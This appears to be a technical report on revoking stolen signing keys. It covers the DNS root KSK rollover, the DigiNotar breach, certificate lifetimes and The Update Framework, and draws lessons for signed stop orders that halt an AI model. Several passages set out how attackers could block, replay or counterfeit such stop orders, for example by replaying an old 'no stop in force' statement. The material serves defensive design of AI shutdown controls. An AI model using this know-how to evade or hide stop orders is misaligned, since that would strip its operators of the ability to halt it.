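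ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), which summarises public comments on a plan to change the root's signature algorithm, records some specialists' objections to the stock of pre-signed key sets. For such changes, IANA signs several parallel batches so that it can go forward, hold or back out at the start of a quarter. Michael StJohns, who wrote the standard for replacing DNSSEC trust anchors, and another commenter warned that someone could replay old batches after ICANN had moved on, and that the plan did not describe who would guard them. A third commenter called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN's security advisory committee supported the back-out batches as a safety valve. ICANN replied that parallel batches were existing practice under existing controls, and took the replay concern under advisement. Its reply is a fair answer about how well the stock is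 guarded but doesn't resolve the replay objection, because guarding the stock doesn't shorten the life of a key set that has already leaked.

(ICANN also uses the phrase "exposure window", for the roughly 110 days in which an attacker could try to work out a ZSK by brute-force computation. A thief doesn't need to compute anything, and the fourth-quarter ZSK would be usable for 125 days, from 19 September to 22 January.)

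### When a ceremony cannot take place

Signing ahead protects the root when a ceremony is blocked, and the operators needed that protection twice in 2020. In February, the lock on a safe failed, and ICANN had to postpone a ceremony by a few days until workers got the safe open. The ceremony covered the quarter beginning on 1 April. Under the present rules, it would have been due by 28 February, and the key sets that Verisign already had would have lasted until 11 April, so the delay put no signature at risk. But a stop order that needed something from that safe would have had to wait for days.

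In April 2020, when the pandemic kept the crypto officers from travelling, IANA signed key sets for three quarters in one session instead of the usual one quarter. Under the present rules, the last of them would have expired on 12 April 2021, almost a year after the ceremony. Verisign also had to prepare the later ZSKs in advance, so there were more keys to guard for longer. This seems to have been worthwhile for the root, because a lapse would have stopped validation across the internet.

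IANA's present rules allow this again, but change where the extra key sets are kept. Normally, signatures on a key set must expire within 180 days. If IANA expects people or sites to be unavailable, it may sign further ahead, but it keeps the extra signatures and passes them to Verisign only once they fall within the 180-day limit. Both operators and their executives have to agree. Under IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure*, staff first estimate how long the disruption will last, with expert help where possible.

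Someone who broke into Verisign would not find the withheld key sets. IANA could presumably withhold key sets in ordinary quarters too and send each one shortly before its slot, which would bring the 87-day case down towards 17 days. Verisign would then depend on receiving a key set from IANA every ten days instead of every three months. IANA would not need to use the offline key any more often.

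The 33-day rule also covers the loss of the KSK. If a ceremony shows that the HSM has permanently lost the key, IANA commits to publishing an interim trust anchor within 48 hours and then giving resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. The two periods total 32 days, which just fits within the 33 days of signatures that Verisign has left.

### Replacing the root key

Every resolver that checks signatures has to store a new key-signing key (KSK) as a trust anchor, and nobody has a list of these resolvers. RFC 5011 defines the automatic method for updating them. IANA adds the new KSK to the key set and signs the set with the old one. A resolver that finds the new key waits 30 days, or the key set's time to live (TTL) if that is longer, and accepts the key as a trust anchor if it is still there. IANA then starts signing with the new KSK, later publishes the old one marked as revoked,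 and finally removes it.

The 30-day wait is a safeguard in case someone steals the old KSK. The thief could use it to introduce a KSK of their own, but the resolver drops the thief's key if it receives a genuine key set without that key during the 30 days. This gives the real operator a month to notice, provided that genuine key sets still reach the resolver.

IANA planned the first replacement for October 2017. Some resolvers report which trust anchors they hold, and in the months before the change these reports were confusing. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that some resolvers reported keys the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new KSK on one occasion and only the old one on another. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers and resolver operators. The replacement went ahead on 11 October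 2018 with a few disruptions, which better preparation could have prevented.

The plan was to repeat this every three years, but the second replacement came eight years after the first. The pandemic disrupted ceremonies in 2020 and 2021. IANA generated a new KSK in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs, and they would have gone out of service before the key did. It then moved to another manufacturer's HSMs and generated the present key, KSK-2024. IANA published the key in the root zone on 11 January 2025, resolvers using RFC 5011 could accept it from 10 February, and it replaced KSK-2017 on 11 October 2026 (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). IANA first used the key 638 days after publishing it, although the automatic method requires a wait of only 30.

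The extra time was for resolvers that don't update automatically. One of the four common resolver programs listed by Arends does not use RFC 5011 and gets new keys from software updates. Some operators set the trust anchor by hand. ICANN estimates that new keys can take months to years to reach resolvers in these ways.

Even after all that time, it was hard to know how many resolvers were ready. In July, ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) put adoption at more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys. In April, APNIC had sent test queries through ordinary users' devices and found the new key for fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures. APNIC thought this result improbable. Its test relied on an error response that leads devices to try another resolver, and when it added one more query to make the test stricter, the figure fell from 17% to 12%.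 The 95% figure looks closer to the truth, but it covers only resolvers that report, and it counts a resolver with millions of users the same as one on a laptop.

The change seems to have gone well. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that the switch had finished as planned. ICANN had received reports of affected systems and was still assessing whether the change had caused the problems, but the notice gives no number of failures. A resolver without KSK-2024 could have kept working from stored key sets for up to 48 hours, so most failures should have appeared by the announcement, though some may not yet have been reported. IANA is due to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the key set on 22 March, 800 days after KSK-2024 was first published.

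### Recovering from a stolen root key

A thief who had the KSK could sign new key sets with any dates and list any ZSK, so expiry dates would not limit the attack. Each resolver would remain vulnerable until it stopped accepting the stolen key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers both theft and loss, but theft is much harder to handle because IANA and the thief could both introduce new keys with valid signatures. After a loss, nobody else can sign with the old key, and resolver operators only have to install the new one in time.

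IANA commits to publishing an interim trust anchor within 48 hours of a theft too. It expects that "in favorable circumstances" the automatic method could then move resolvers to a permanent new key. That method would take at least 30 days, and IANA would have to sign the new key's introduction with the stolen key. If the thief controlled a resolver's traffic, the thief's candidate key would last the 30 days and IANA's would never reach the resolver. That resolver would need to get the new anchor another way, such as through a software update or manual installation by an administrator.

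Judging by the 2025 reports, a large majority of resolvers would accept a new key soon after the 30 days, but some would keep the old one for years. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the original root key in July 2026, seven years after IANA revoked it. APNIC suspects that operating-system updates keep putting it back. This is harmless as long as nobody has the private key, but those resolvers would still accept signatures from a thief who had it.

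Recovery would be much quicker if resolvers already held a second trust anchor. Most now accept both KSK-2017 and KSK-2024, and will until 11 January 2027. If someone stole KSK-2024 in November, IANA could hold a ceremony, revoke it and return to signing with KSK-2017 without a 30-day wait. IANA's rules allow it to reverse the changeover until it begins revoking KSK-2017. After that, resolvers will have only KSK-2024 until IANA publishes the next key.

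The operator with 1,000 servers controls all its verifiers, so it could install two root public keys on each from the start and keep the matching private keys in different buildings. Under RFC 5011, a revocation counts only if the key being revoked has signed it. A thief who has one of the two keys therefore can't cancel the other, and a revocation of the stolen key has the same effect whoever sends it. The operator still has to get the revocation to every server before the thief's own candidate key completes its waiting period.

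## Certificate authorities and the slow cancellation of stolen authority

The operators of the internet's naming root cannot cancel a stolen online key before its signatures expire. The system behind secure websites has had a way to cancel keys since the 1990s, but for most of that time cancellation worked poorly against the attackers it was meant to stop. The industry is now turning to certificates that expire sooner.

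When a browser opens an https address, the website sends it a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, that links a public key to a domain name. DNSSEC has a single root, but browsers trust more than a hundred roots, and most certificate authorities can sign a certificate for any domain name. A thief can therefore impersonate Google by breaking into any of those authorities, even one that Google doesn't use.

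### From the root to the website

A certificate authority keeps its root key offline and uses it to certify a few intermediate keys, which stay online and sign website certificates. Each website has its own private key and proves to visitors that it holds that key. The browser checks the whole chain, from the website's certificate up to a trust anchor in the browser or operating system.

| Key | What it may sign | Deadline for revoking it after a theft |
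|---|---|---|
| Root | Certificates for intermediates, and the list of revoked intermediates | None; browser makers have to remove it |
| Intermediate | Website certificates, and the list of revoked website certificates | 7 days |
| Website | Its own connections with visitors, but no certificates | 24 hours |

A field in each certificate determines whether its key may sign other certificates, so a thief with a website's key can impersonate that website but can't certify another one.

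Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, announced two new roots and six new intermediates in *Upcoming Changes to Let's Encrypt Certificates*. Its standard certificates are due to switch to them on 13 May 2026. Many devices do not yet store the new roots, so Let's Encrypt has also signed them with its older roots. This is called cross-signing, and it lets a device that trusts only an old root complete the chain. Cross-signing avoids the long wait that the DNS root's operators had when they replaced their key, but it also gives a browser more than one path to the same certificate, which matters when someone wants to stop devices from trusting a key.

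### The deadlines

The seven-day and 24-hour deadlines come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, in the version that took effect on 16 June 2026. The Forum is a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and browser makers. (The CA/Browser Forum lists a later release, of 7 September, which concerns DNSSEC.)

A certificate authority has 24 hours to revoke a website certificate once it has evidence that someone has stolen the key. For less urgent problems, such as inaccurate information in the certificate, it has five days. It has seven days to revoke an intermediate certificate, whatever the reason, including a stolen key.

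The more dangerous theft therefore has the longer deadline. The Forum gives no reason in the rules, but it probably allows more time because someone has to bring the root key into use to revoke an intermediate, and because every website below that intermediate needs a new certificate before its old one stops working. Since 1 December 2025, authorities have also had to include a plan for mass revocation in their published practices.

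An authority can publish its revocations in a certificate revocation list, a signed and dated file listing the serial numbers of cancelled certificates. It must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even if nothing has changed, it must renew the list for website certificates every four or seven days, depending on what other checks it offers, but the root's list only every twelve months.

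The yearly interval lets the root key stay in its safe. But a list that the authority replaces once a year has to remain acceptable for about a year. A thief who steals an intermediate key in March and controls a browser's connection can keep replaying the list from January, just as an attacker can replay old key sets from the DNS root.

In the exposure window formula, these rules limit R, the time to revoke. They do little to limit D, because the deadline starts only when the authority has evidence. They also do little to limit S, the time for the revocation to reach the verifiers, because the Forum wrote "No stipulation" under browsers' duties to check, with a note that browsers should check.

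### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites and government services. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to sign false certificates for Google and dozens of other names. The security company Fox-IT investigated and published an interim report within a week and a full report a year later. The dates below are from the full report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

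| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into two public web servers running outdated software |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that contains the signing servers |
| 10 July | The signing servers issue the first false certificates |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a routine check, which then exposes false certificates |
| 20 July | The last known false certificates appear |
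| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google traffic in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts his browser's warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government publicly withdraws its trust |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar detected the intrusion 32 days after the first break-in, and the public learned of the problem 40 days later. The company's staff found false certificates in July, revoked them in three rounds and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the intrusion. They told neither the browser makers nor the public. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's security agency ENISA, lists this failure to report the attack at once as the first of its three main concerns.

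Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, all from two of the eight signing servers, and warned that the list was incomplete. Some 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA". According to Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, these were probably ordinary certificates despite their names. If so, the intruder could not have used them to sign other certificates.

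#### Which part of the split failed

On paper, DigiNotar had strong protections. The signing servers had their own section of the network and stood in a guarded room with a hand scanner. A hardware security module (HSM) held the private keys, and two people had to approve each certificate request.

The network connections undid much of this. Customers' requests arrived at a public web server, and a program on the protected network regularly collected them, so the two had to be connected. The firewall also had many exceptions. The intruder tunnelled through machines that could reach the signing servers. Prins found that all eight servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's login opened them all, and its password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The intruder was viewing certificate-request pages on the root's server less than three hours after the first trace of activity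 on the protected network.

DigiNotar's HSM did not stop the intruder either. Its keys worked only after an employee inserted a smartcard and typed a PIN, but an active key could automatically sign whatever the server sent. The two-person approval took place earlier, in a separate program, and the intruder bypassed it by sending requests directly to the signing software. This made copying a key unnecessary, and there is no sign that anyone copied one.

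DigiNotar's root key was online when it should have been offline. Fox-IT inferred this because the root's server was producing revocation lists automatically, which it could do only if the root key was active in the HSM. The need to revoke certificates seems to have been at least part of the reason the key that most needed protection was available to an intruder. An authority that follows today's yearly schedule can sign the root's revocation list at a ceremony and then lock the key away again.

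The logs contain no record of false certificates from the root. However, the intruder controlled the servers that stored those logs, and Fox-IT found serial numbers on the root's server that matched no known certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore could not rule out misuse of the root.

Investigators could rule out misuse of one authority, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had broken into its server too, but DigiNotar reported that the smartcard for its keys had stayed in a vault throughout. This is close to a natural experiment on offline keys, since the intruder had the same access to this server as to the others. The finding depends on DigiNotar's word about the smartcard, although the server's logs also show no activity in that period.

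An AI operator can't keep its online stop key in a vault like that, because the key has to be ready to sign. The signing device or the verifiers therefore have to check that a person has approved an order, so that an intruder on the server can't skip the check.

#### The certificate nobody had on record

The July revocations missed the most harmful certificate, which was valid for every Google address. By Prins's counts, the three rounds covered 332 certificates and left unrevoked about 200 of those that Fox-IT later identified, including the Google one. A search of the signing software did not find the Google certificate, and its serial number survived only in a deleted database file. On 29 August, staff had to create a second certificate with the same serial number before the software would let them revoke the original.

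Until then, browsers that checked the certificate received the wrong answer. They used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a browser sends a certificate's serial number to the authority and receives a signed reply. DigiNotar's server followed the standard and replied "good" for any number it had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. Between 30 July and 29 August it sent 654,313 such replies about the false Google certificate to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran.

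On 1 September, at Fox-IT's suggestion, DigiNotar reversed its server's rule so that every serial number was treated as revoked unless it appeared in the company's records. This cancelled all the remaining false certificates without anyone having to find them. A stop-order operator can do the same with online keys by giving verifiers a list of the valid ones. This is easier with two or three keys than with the millions of certificates a large certificate authority has.

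DigiNotar's logs also recorded the "good" replies, and Fox-IT used those logs to estimate how many people the attack had reached and where they were. If browsers had checked the certificate without contacting any server, investigators would have known much less.

#### How browsers ended trust

DigiNotar could revoke certificates, but browser makers could no longer rely on it to know which ones existed, so they stopped trusting DigiNotar itself. Mozilla (2011), the maker of Firefox, removed DigiNotar's root from its software. According to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), Microsoft removed DigiNotar's roots from the list of trusted roots used by all then-current versions of Windows.

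Removing the DigiNotar root was not enough, because another authority might have cross-signed a DigiNotar key, and a browser could then still build a chain through that authority's root. In a second advisory, on 6 September, Mozilla (2011) announced that Firefox 6.0.2 would explicitly reject the DigiNotar root and several intermediates, whatever other signatures they had. Microsoft also had to issue a further update against cross-signed intermediates (Frantzen, *More DigiNotar intermediate certificates blocklisted at Microsoft*).

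Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) called the removal permanent. Mozilla's reasons included the unknown scope of the breach and DigiNotar's silence about it, which Mozilla found especially troubling because some of the false certificates were for its own add-ons site. With a properly offline root, DigiNotar could have revoked the affected intermediates and certified new ones, and the scope of the breach would have been much clearer. DigiNotar might still have lost the browsers' trust for keeping quiet.

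Cancelling DigiNotar's authority also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Dutch government services relied on its certificates, and the government at first asked Mozilla to exempt them. Mozilla agreed, but the government withdrew the request after an audit, according to Mozilla's explanation as quoted on a Launchpad page. DigiNotar revoked the government certificates on 28 September, 25 days after the government publicly withdrew its trust, and most of the remaining public certificates on 1 November. Even then the tax administration kept using some of them, with extra security measures. An operator is more likely to cancel a suspect key promptly if a replacement is already in place and cancelling the key doesn't break anything else.

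### Why revocation often failed to reach the browser

The attacker in Iran could easily have defeated even a correct revocation. To impersonate a website, an attacker has to control part of the victim's connection, and can usually use that control to block the browser's request to the OCSP server. Browsers generally accepted the certificate if no reply came, a practice called soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Some older browsers, including Internet Explorer 6, did not send the request at all.

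Browser makers let browsers accept certificates that they could not check for revocation. If browsers refused them, an outage at one authority's OCSP server would make all its customers' websites unreachable, and anyone who could take that server offline could do this deliberately. Hotel and airport networks also block most traffic until the user logs in, sometimes through a secure page whose certificate the browser can't check yet, so a strict browser could not load that page.

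Besides blocking, an attacker can replay an old OCSP reply. Current rules allow a reply to be valid for up to ten days, so someone who saved a "good" reply just before a revocation could reuse it for more than a week.

A server that receives an AI stop order faces the same choice when it can't find out whether the signing key is still valid. Obeying may let a thief with a revoked key halt the model, while refusing lets an attacker block a real stop by cutting off the status check. The choice can differ by type of order, as it did on the railway. If the server accepted stop orders but refused resume orders when the check failed, the model would end up halted in both cases.

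#### Lists that browser makers push

The DigiNotar updates suggested a better method. A browser's maker can send it a list of revoked certificates in advance, so the browser doesn't have to look up each certificate online when it appears. The browser can then check certificates without a connection, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking traffic at the moment of the attack.

Google introduced such lists in Chrome in 2012 as CRLSets. These small lists contain only selected revocations, mainly for emergencies, so a stolen key from an ordinary website may never appear. Mozilla followed in 2015 with OneCRL, which mostly covers intermediate certificates. Each intermediate matters a great deal, but there are few of them, so a complete list is short.

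Covering every website certificate took longer because a plain list would be too big to send to every browser. Mozilla's CRLite compresses the whole set into a few megabytes, with small regular updates, and Firefox began using it by default on desktop computers in 2025. CRLite relies on public logs in which authorities now record the certificates they issue. Browsers increasingly refuse certificates missing from these logs, which also makes it harder for a certificate like the false Google one to go unnoticed.

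An attacker who can block a browser's updates for weeks can still keep it on an old list. Interfering with a single connection isn't enough, since laptops and phones move between networks. Blocking updates to 1,000 servers in one data centre would be easier, so those servers also need a time limit that works without any message reaching them.

### Certificates that expire sooner

A short validity period limits how long a stolen certificate can be used, and the industry is moving toward shorter periods. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule that reduces the maximum life of a website certificate, then 398 days, in three steps.

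| Issued from | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Authorities can therefore no longer issue one-year certificates, although some older ones will remain valid until April 2027. The schedule also shortens how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the domain, with the limit falling to ten days by 2029.

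Let's Encrypt has gone further. Its certificates have lasted 90 days since it started in 2015, and in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, it promises a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. It has also dropped OCSP, partly because each request let the authority see which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The Forum made OCSP optional in March 2024. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates on 7 May 2025 and shut the service down 91 days later, on 6 August, when the last certificates with such an address had expired. It still publishes revocation lists.

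In early 2025, ISRG, the parent organisation of Let's Encrypt, announced a trial of much shorter-lived certificates in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*. They became available to everyone on 15 January 2026. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) says they last exactly 160 hours and are a way to depend less on revocation, which he calls unreliable. The Forum's rules reflect the same view, because they do not require an authority to revoke certificates this short-lived.

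The table below compares the exposure windows for a stolen website key. It assumes that the key is stolen just after the authority issues the certificate, that the authority takes the full 24 hours allowed for revocation, and that a pushed list takes another 24 hours to reach browsers.

| Certificate | Owner notices after 1 day | Owner never notices |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no working revocation | 365 days | 365 days |
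| One year, with a pushed list | 3 days | 365 days |
| Six days (160 hours), no revocation | 6.7 days | 6.7 days |

On these figures, the pushed list gives the shortest window if the owner notices the theft within about 4.7 days. DigiNotar took nine days to notice its first false certificates and 50 days to revoke the Google one, so a short-lived certificate is far better for thefts like that. An operator can also use both, since a six-day certificate can still be revoked.

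The false Google certificate was valid for two years. If it had lasted only 160 hours, it would have expired on 17 July, 18 days before the large-scale interception began. The newest of the known false certificates would have expired on 27 July. The intruder might have moved faster, though, and someone who controls the signing software may be able to choose the expiry date. Short lifetimes limit such an intruder only if browsers reject certificates that are valid for too long. Verifiers of stop orders could likewise refuse any delegation that lasts longer than a fixed maximum.

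None of these steps shortens the life of an intermediate certificate, which often lasts several years. The Forum's schedule applies only to website certificates. If an intermediate key is stolen, browsers still depend on the seven-day deadline and the lists that browser makers push. The stop-order scheme has no third level, so its online key corresponds to an intermediate, and the web's long-lived intermediates are a poor model for it.

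### When a renewal fails

Let's Encrypt offers six-day certificates, but says the vast majority of those it issues still last 90 days. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* quotes Let's Encrypt as having no plan to make six days the default, and as recommending the shorter certificates to customers who have fully automated their renewals.

The reason is that when a missed renewal lets a certificate expire, browsers show a warning page and most visitors leave. A website that renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days has a month to fix a fault. A 160-hour certificate renewed at the halfway point needs about 110 renewals a year and leaves only 80 hours for repairs each time. A fault that starts on Friday evening could take the site down on Tuesday morning. If the authority itself is unavailable for longer than 80 hours, every customer with short certificates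 goes down together.

Website owners also get less warning than they used to. According to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, the authority planned, from 4 June 2025, to stop emailing customers about certificates they had failed to renew. Owners now need their own monitoring.

Firefox runs an add-on, a small program that extends the browser, only if Mozilla has signed it. As on the web, the signatures depend on an offline root and an online intermediate. Mozilla let the intermediate's certificate expire on 4 May 2019, and Firefox began to disable add-ons for users around the world, including some security tools. Users of Tor Browser, an anonymity browser built on Firefox, lost an add-on that blocks dangerous scripts.

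Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, described the repair a few days later. The root key was in an offline HSM, so an engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept it. The team's first few attempts at the new certificate failed, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla then sent out the certificate through a system it normally used for experiments, because this was faster than releasing a new version of Firefox. Users who had switched that system off had to wait for the new version.

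An AI operator whose online stop key had expired would face the same two delays during an incident: an emergency key ceremony and slow delivery.

The operator would probably also learn of an expired delegation later than Mozilla learned of its expired certificate. People use browser add-ons and websites constantly, so they notice an expired certificate within minutes. An operator may not need its stop key for months, and no one would notice the expired delegation until someone tried to halt the model and the servers refused. The operator with 1,000 servers could avoid this by signing a harmless test order every day with the same key. Each server would run all its usual checks and report whether it would have obeyed.

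## Software updates that survive stolen keys

In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. A passphrase protected the signing key, but Fedora's staff typed it on that same server, so the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same. Around the same time, someone got into a signing system at Red Hat, which makes another version of Linux, and used it to sign malicious copies of a remote-login program. Red Hat believes that its custom hardware kept the key safe, but the company had no secure way to make customers' computers reject the signed copies.

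*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts both cases and presents The Update Framework (TUF), a design meant to cope with them. The paper treats an intruder who can get files signed the same as one who has copied the key, which also fits the DigiNotar break-in a year later. TUF divides the authority to sign among several keys, so that one theft does limited harm. It also lets a computer detect that someone is withholding newer information, usually much sooner than DNSSEC's 21-day signatures would. This matters for stop orders because an attacker who can't forge an order may still be able to hide one.

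### Four roles with different powers

A TUF repository is a server that offers software along with four signed files describing it. Each file has its own role, a set of keys with a quorum rule.

| Role | What its file lists | Where the keys are | Usual validity | Usual quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and quorum for every role, including root | Offline | Months to years | Two or more |
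| Targets | The size and fingerprint of each software file | Offline | Until the next expected release | Two or more |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline in the specification, sometimes online in practice | Slightly longer than the time between changes | One |
| Timestamp | The version and fingerprint of the current snapshot file | Online | Days | One |

(A fingerprint is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.) The snapshot role is useful mainly in large repositories, where the targets role delegates to other people who each sign a separate targets file. Without a snapshot file, an attacker could combine one developer's new file with another's old one.

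Samuel and colleagues define the risk of a key as the chance of its theft multiplied by the harm the theft would cause. They concede that nobody can measure either quantity well, but the relative risks of the keys are clear enough. A program has to sign new timestamp files day and night, which makes the timestamp key the easiest to steal, so Samuel and colleagues gave it the least power. The root keys can change everything, so their holders use them as rarely as possible. The current specification from The Update Framework forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

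A stop-order operator can't follow that rule exactly, because its stop key has to be online. Resuming a model, like installing an update, can usually wait until enough key holders have signed, so the operator could require signatures from a quorum of offline keys to resume, as TUF does with the targets role.

Samuel and colleagues recommend that even small projects require two signatures for root and targets and store the keys on separate systems, because one break-in can take keys kept together. However, a June 2026 status page from the information company Thomson Reuters (2026) names one person as the only required signer for both root and targets. Each of these files is valid for about a year, while online keys sign the other two files for about a week at a time. A thief with that person's root key could take over the repository. Morphir's *tool release metadata*, the rules of an open-source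 project, requires at least two root signatures in production. With exactly two keys, though, losing either one blocks the next root file.

How long the root file stays valid also varies. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses 26 weeks as an example, while Samuel and colleagues consider several years reasonable for some projects, partly because using the keys often exposes them. They want the timestamp file to expire quickly, but it has to stay valid long enough to be distributed. If the servers that copy a repository synchronise once a day, that means at least one to two days.

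### How a client checks for an update

The client is the program that looks for updates, and it starts with a root file that came with the software. That file is the client's trust anchor, although it contains several keys instead of one. The specification has the client work through these steps:

1. It notes the time and uses it for every expiry check in this run, so that no file expires halfway through.
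2. It asks for the next root file. A client with version 7 accepts version 8 only if a quorum of the keys in version 7 and a quorum of the keys in version 8 have signed it. It repeats this until it finds no newer version, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. The number has to be higher than that of the stored copy.
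4. If there is a new snapshot file, it checks the fingerprint given in the timestamp file, the signature and the expiry date. It also checks that no targets file has gone back to a lower version or disappeared from the list.
5. It makes similar checks on the targets file.
6. It downloads the software and compares its size and fingerprint with those in the targets file.

The client saves each accepted file to disk, so the version numbers survive a restart.

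An attacker can also exploit the rule that version numbers may only rise, which is called a fast-forward attack. Suppose a thief uses the timestamp key to sign a file numbered 2,000,000,000. A client that accepts it will then reject every genuine timestamp file, because those are still numbered in the thousands. To recover, the root holders replace the timestamp key. Clients that see the change delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, so they can accept lower version numbers again.

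The operator with 1,000 servers needs a similar rule. Its servers reject any order whose number isn't higher than the last. A thief with the online key could therefore send one order with the highest possible number and block every later order, even after the operator revoked the key. The servers can avoid this by keeping a separate count for each delegation. The replacement key's count then starts from one, and nobody can replay the old key's orders because the servers no longer accept that key.

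### Replacing root keys with two quorums

Suppose root file 7 lists five keys and requires three signatures, and someone steals one of the keys. The holders write root file 8, which replaces the stolen key with a new one. Three holders whose keys appear in both files can meet both files' signature requirements, and clients switch at their next check. Clients don't need the 30-day wait that a new DNS root key requires, because a thief with one of the five keys can't add another key alone.

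The old quorum proves that the previous holders agreed to the change. The new quorum proves that enough of the new holders have working private keys, which presumably guards against a clerical error that would give authority to keys nobody has.

A computer that has been off for a year may be several root files behind. It downloads the missing files in order and checks each against the one before, ignoring every expiry date except that of the last file. The repository must therefore keep all its old root files available.

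This also means retired keys remain dangerous for a while. Someone who collects three keys from file 7 after their holders have retired them can sign a false file 8, and a computer that still has file 7 would accept it. An AI operator should destroy retired root keys, or guard them until every server has updated to the newer file.

The method doesn't work once a thief has a full quorum. In that case The Update Framework recommends delivering new root keys by another route and says it is safest to assume the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines. Someone also has to install a new trust anchor on every machine if the holders of a 3-of-5 root lose three keys.

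### What each stolen key gives an attacker

The table below follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues but uses the current role names. It assumes the thief has enough keys to meet each role's quorum and can answer the client's requests, for example by controlling its network. If several files limit an attack, the attack ends when the first of them expires.

| Stolen keys | Install malicious software | Hide new updates | Combine files from different dates |
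|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
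| Root | Yes | Without limit | Yes |

A "No" under hiding updates means that the stolen keys give an attacker no extra ability to hide them. Even without any key, anyone who controls the network can hide an update until the current timestamp file expires.

The row for the targets keys understates the risk for many real repositories. If a program automatically signs new snapshot and timestamp files for any properly signed targets file on the server, a thief with a quorum of targets keys only has to sign and upload a targets file. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have nearly full control over what clients install.

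### Freeze attacks

In a freeze attack, an attacker who controls a computer's connection answers each request for updates with old files. The signatures are genuine, so the computer accepts the files as current and keeps running software with known flaws. None of the update systems that Samuel and colleagues surveyed in 2010 used signed files to show that their information was current. Most of those that had any protection against outdated information relied on an encrypted connection, which requires a key on a public-facing server.

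TUF can't force an update through a blocked connection, but the timestamp file lets the client detect the blockage. The file expires soon after a program signs it, and a working repository always has a newer one. If a client can get only an expired file, either the repository has failed or someone is interfering. The client reports the problem, and TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it.

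The order of the specification's steps could mislead a programmer, because the client compares version numbers before it checks the expiry date. If the downloaded timestamp file has the same number as the stored one, the client ends the run without an error, since this normally means nothing has changed. An attacker could therefore keep resending the stored file after it had expired, and a client that followed only these steps would never report an error. A separate rule in the specification forbids clients to trust any expired file. This rule prevents the attack if the client also applies it to the copy on its own disk.

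### Hiding a stop order

Suppose the operator with 1,000 servers publishes a numbered status statement, "no stop in force" or "stop in force", and each server fetches the latest one every minute. A program signs a new statement each evening, and each is valid for seven days, like the timestamp file at Thomson Reuters.

On Monday at 18:00 the program signs statement 412, "no stop in force". On Tuesday at 14:00 the operator finds that the model is misbehaving, signs a stop order and publishes statement 413, "stop in force". An attacker who has broken into the data centre's router, but has no keys, makes it discard the stop order and statement 413 and answer every request with statement 412. Each server accepts statement 412 because its signature is genuine, its delegation is valid, it hasn't expired and its number is no lower than the last. The model keeps running until statement 412 expires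 the following Monday at 18:00, six days and four hours after the operator signed the stop order.

Without status statements, a server can't distinguish a blocked stop order from the absence of one. Shorter validity periods for these statements reduce the delay in detecting a blocked order, but they also make the system more sensitive to ordinary faults.

| Each statement lasts | New statement | Longest time a stop stays hidden | An outage can leave servers without a valid statement after | Signatures a day |
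|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6 days | 1 |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | 24 |
| 5 minutes | Every minute | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1,440 |

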